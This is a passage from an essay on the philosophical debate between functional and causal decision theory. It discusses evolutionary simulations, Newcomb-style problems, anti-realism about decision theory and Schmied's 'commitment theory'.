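| Cooperator | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

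FDT agents start ahead because they exploit the cooperators and mostly cooperate with each other. The cooperators earn the least and should die out first. Once only FDT agents and defectors remain, FDT agents who keep to this strategy stay ahead if they make up more than about 6% of the population. Below that share, they lose more by mistaking defectors for FDT agents than they gain from cooperation. Topper reports that FDT performs well across the games he studied.

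The model does answer the common doubt that FDT's advantage requires perfect predictors or exact copies. A fairly good signal is enough. Topper makes the same point with two players whose decisions match 80% of the time. By FDT's calculation, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above 75%.

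Topper's program copies the agents who earn the most, so it already judges agents by their success. It therefore can't settle the philosophical questions about what it means to be rational, some of which Topper hopes his approach will dissolve. A causal theorist can also easily explain why FDT agents spread. Their type *causes* the signal, and the signal causes others to cooperate with them.

The program also selects for behaviour, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Agents who followed the fixed rule "cooperate with anyone who gives the FDT signal" would spread just as well if they gave that signal too. Followers of CDT who cared only about their own kind might also do as well. Topper leaves out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity, so the model can't show that FDT is better than EDT either.

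The same difficulty arises with people. Topper suggests that people partly reveal their intentions, as poker players do, and that evolution may have built honour into the way we reason. Schwarz would say that evolution built it into what we want. Keeping a burdensome promise is consistent with both explanations.

There is a more general reason to doubt that evolution can tell us what is rational. In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), Garfinkel discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that natural selection could not have directly favoured accurate intuitions about what we should do. If she is right, the spread of a way of choosing is poor evidence that it is correct. But her argument would also cast doubt on causal theorists' intuition that one should take the extra thousand, because that intuition is a product of evolved brains too.

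### A dispute about which question to ask

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thinks much of the disagreement is of this kind. In a passage that Schmied quotes, he attributes academics' lack of interest in theories like FDT largely to a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. He reportedly also thinks that updateless theories are obviously better suited than CDT or EDT to building AI systems, and that most causal theorists would agree that they should stop doing what is right if they could.

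Garfinkel separates the questions more sharply in *Realism and Rationality*. An algorithm can perform well or badly by a chosen measure, but a claim about what people should do doesn't perform at all. He thinks causal theorists already respect this distinction. If asked to choose an algorithm for a machine that will face Newcomb's problems and can't modify itself, a causal theorist wouldn't suggest one that always does what CDT says it should.

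He also imagines an agent who can have brain surgery that will make her take one box, before a perfect predictor examines her. CDT recommends the surgery and later recommends taking both boxes. The surgery would prevent her from taking both, so every course of action open to her includes an act that CDT rejects. This would be a serious defect in a set of instructions for a machine, but a causal theorist who is only saying which acts are rational can accept it.

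*Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "the better decision theory" might mean, and the winner depends on which is meant. If a miracle could override the agent's nature at the moment of choice, CDT's choice in Newcomb's problem would turn out best. EDT's choices are, almost by definition, the ones that correlate with the best results among actual agents. For programmers who want their agents to do well, the best theory depends on what those agents will encounter. The post concludes that once the question is precise enough to have an answer, there is nothing left to debate.

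Garfinkel's discussion suggests a reply. Someone choosing a career could know how happy she would be in each job and how her parents would feel, and still ask what she should do. Likewise, a person holding the blackmailer's letter could know the winner of each of the eight contests and still wonder whether to pay. That question may have no answer, as anti-realists believe. But then no decision theory is correct, including FDT. Garfinkel finds it puzzling that people who doubt there are facts about what someone should do argue about which theory is correct, and he compares them to an atheist who enthusiastically follows debates about which god is the true one.

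MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quotes a correspondent who offers another way to reconcile the two theories. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT.) On this view, nobody's decision theory is wrong, but people write down problems that involve good predictors incorrectly. Once they treat the options as possible outputs of the agent's decision function, standard methods give the right answer. This may well be a convenient way to do the mathematics. But a causal theorist who writes down the agent's act as the option does so because she thinks the act is what the agent is choosing, not because she has made a mistake.

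### Has either side changed the subject?

FDT's defenders mostly don't accept the settlement because, like Soares and Levinstein, they think FDT tells an agent which acts to perform. One of them says the theory isn't called "algorithmic decision theory" because it concerns which outputs an agent produces, however she arrives at them.

Defenders of FDT also think the settlement excuses CDT too easily. They say a theory of rational choice is supposed to help people get what they want, so it has failed if it tells them to become people who ignore it. Parfit argued that such a theory can still be true, but they ask what is then so good about the acts it calls rational. A causal theorist will again point to act success.

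Each side can cite a plausible requirement that the other side's theory violates. Causal theorists cite something like Guaranteed Payoffs, and FDT's defenders cite the requirement that a theory endorse its own use. No theory can meet both in the transparent-box problem if the agent values money. A theory that recommends taking the extra thousand once she sees the million must also recommend, before the forecast, that she become someone who wouldn't take it.

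In a 2019 online exchange, a CDT sympathiser gave more weight to the first requirement but admitted that he could only appeal to intuition. Another participant compared the situation to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can satisfy several reasonable conditions at once, and suggested that there might be no perfect standard of rational choice either.

Causal theorists, in turn, complain that FDT's defenders have stopped talking about the choice in front of the agent. A published decision theorist who defends a "pragmatic" version of FDT came close to agreeing in July 2026. In this version, an agent starts from CDT's recommendation and looks for processes that she has good evidence will match her decisions. She departs from CDT only if treating such a process as varying with her choice would bring her more expected utility. This version doesn't require a general account of when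 two things run the same algorithm, but a causal theorist will still deny that the agent can gain anything by treating a process she doesn't affect as if it varied with her choice.

The same writer compares Bomb to ransomware. Criminals encrypt a company's data only if they expect it to pay, because attacking a company that refuses costs them money and attracts the police. A company known never to pay will rarely be attacked, and if criminals misjudge it, it loses its data by following a good policy. On this account, critics of FDT judge the single bad outcome while its defenders judge the policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle who is correct. A causal theorist can recommend the policy too. But if the company has already lost its data and will never face another attack, its directors still have to decide whether to pay.

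Schmied tries to give them a reason to refuse that doesn't require them to call refusing rational. He invites readers to make a "great commitment", once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. We would then use decision theory to work out which choices are rational, and commitment theory to work out how to make our future selves irrational in useful ways. He calls the commitment tautologically good.

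A commitment made after the forecast, such as a contract to take one box, can come too late to help. Schmied replies that nobody has predicted real people accurately enough for this to matter, which is fair, but it doesn't help with the thought experiments.

It can also be hard to say what the commitment requires. One reader asked whether he had just bound himself to demand $9 whenever he and another person have to agree on how to divide $10. That would be an excellent commitment if the other person knew of it and had made none of her own, but if both had made it, they would get nothing.

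Wei Dai, the commenter who objected to giving up the word "rational" in this way, still hopes for a more elegant account, on which we should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied doesn't regard commitment theory as final either. When a philosopher compared his distinction to the one between act and rule utilitarianism, Schmied answered that FDT's defenders claim something much stranger, that the act which looks irrational at the time is the correct one. He thinks they are right, but he doubts that anyone can justify their claim without metaphysics, such as the claim that what the person in Bomb sees in front of her is almost certainly not real.
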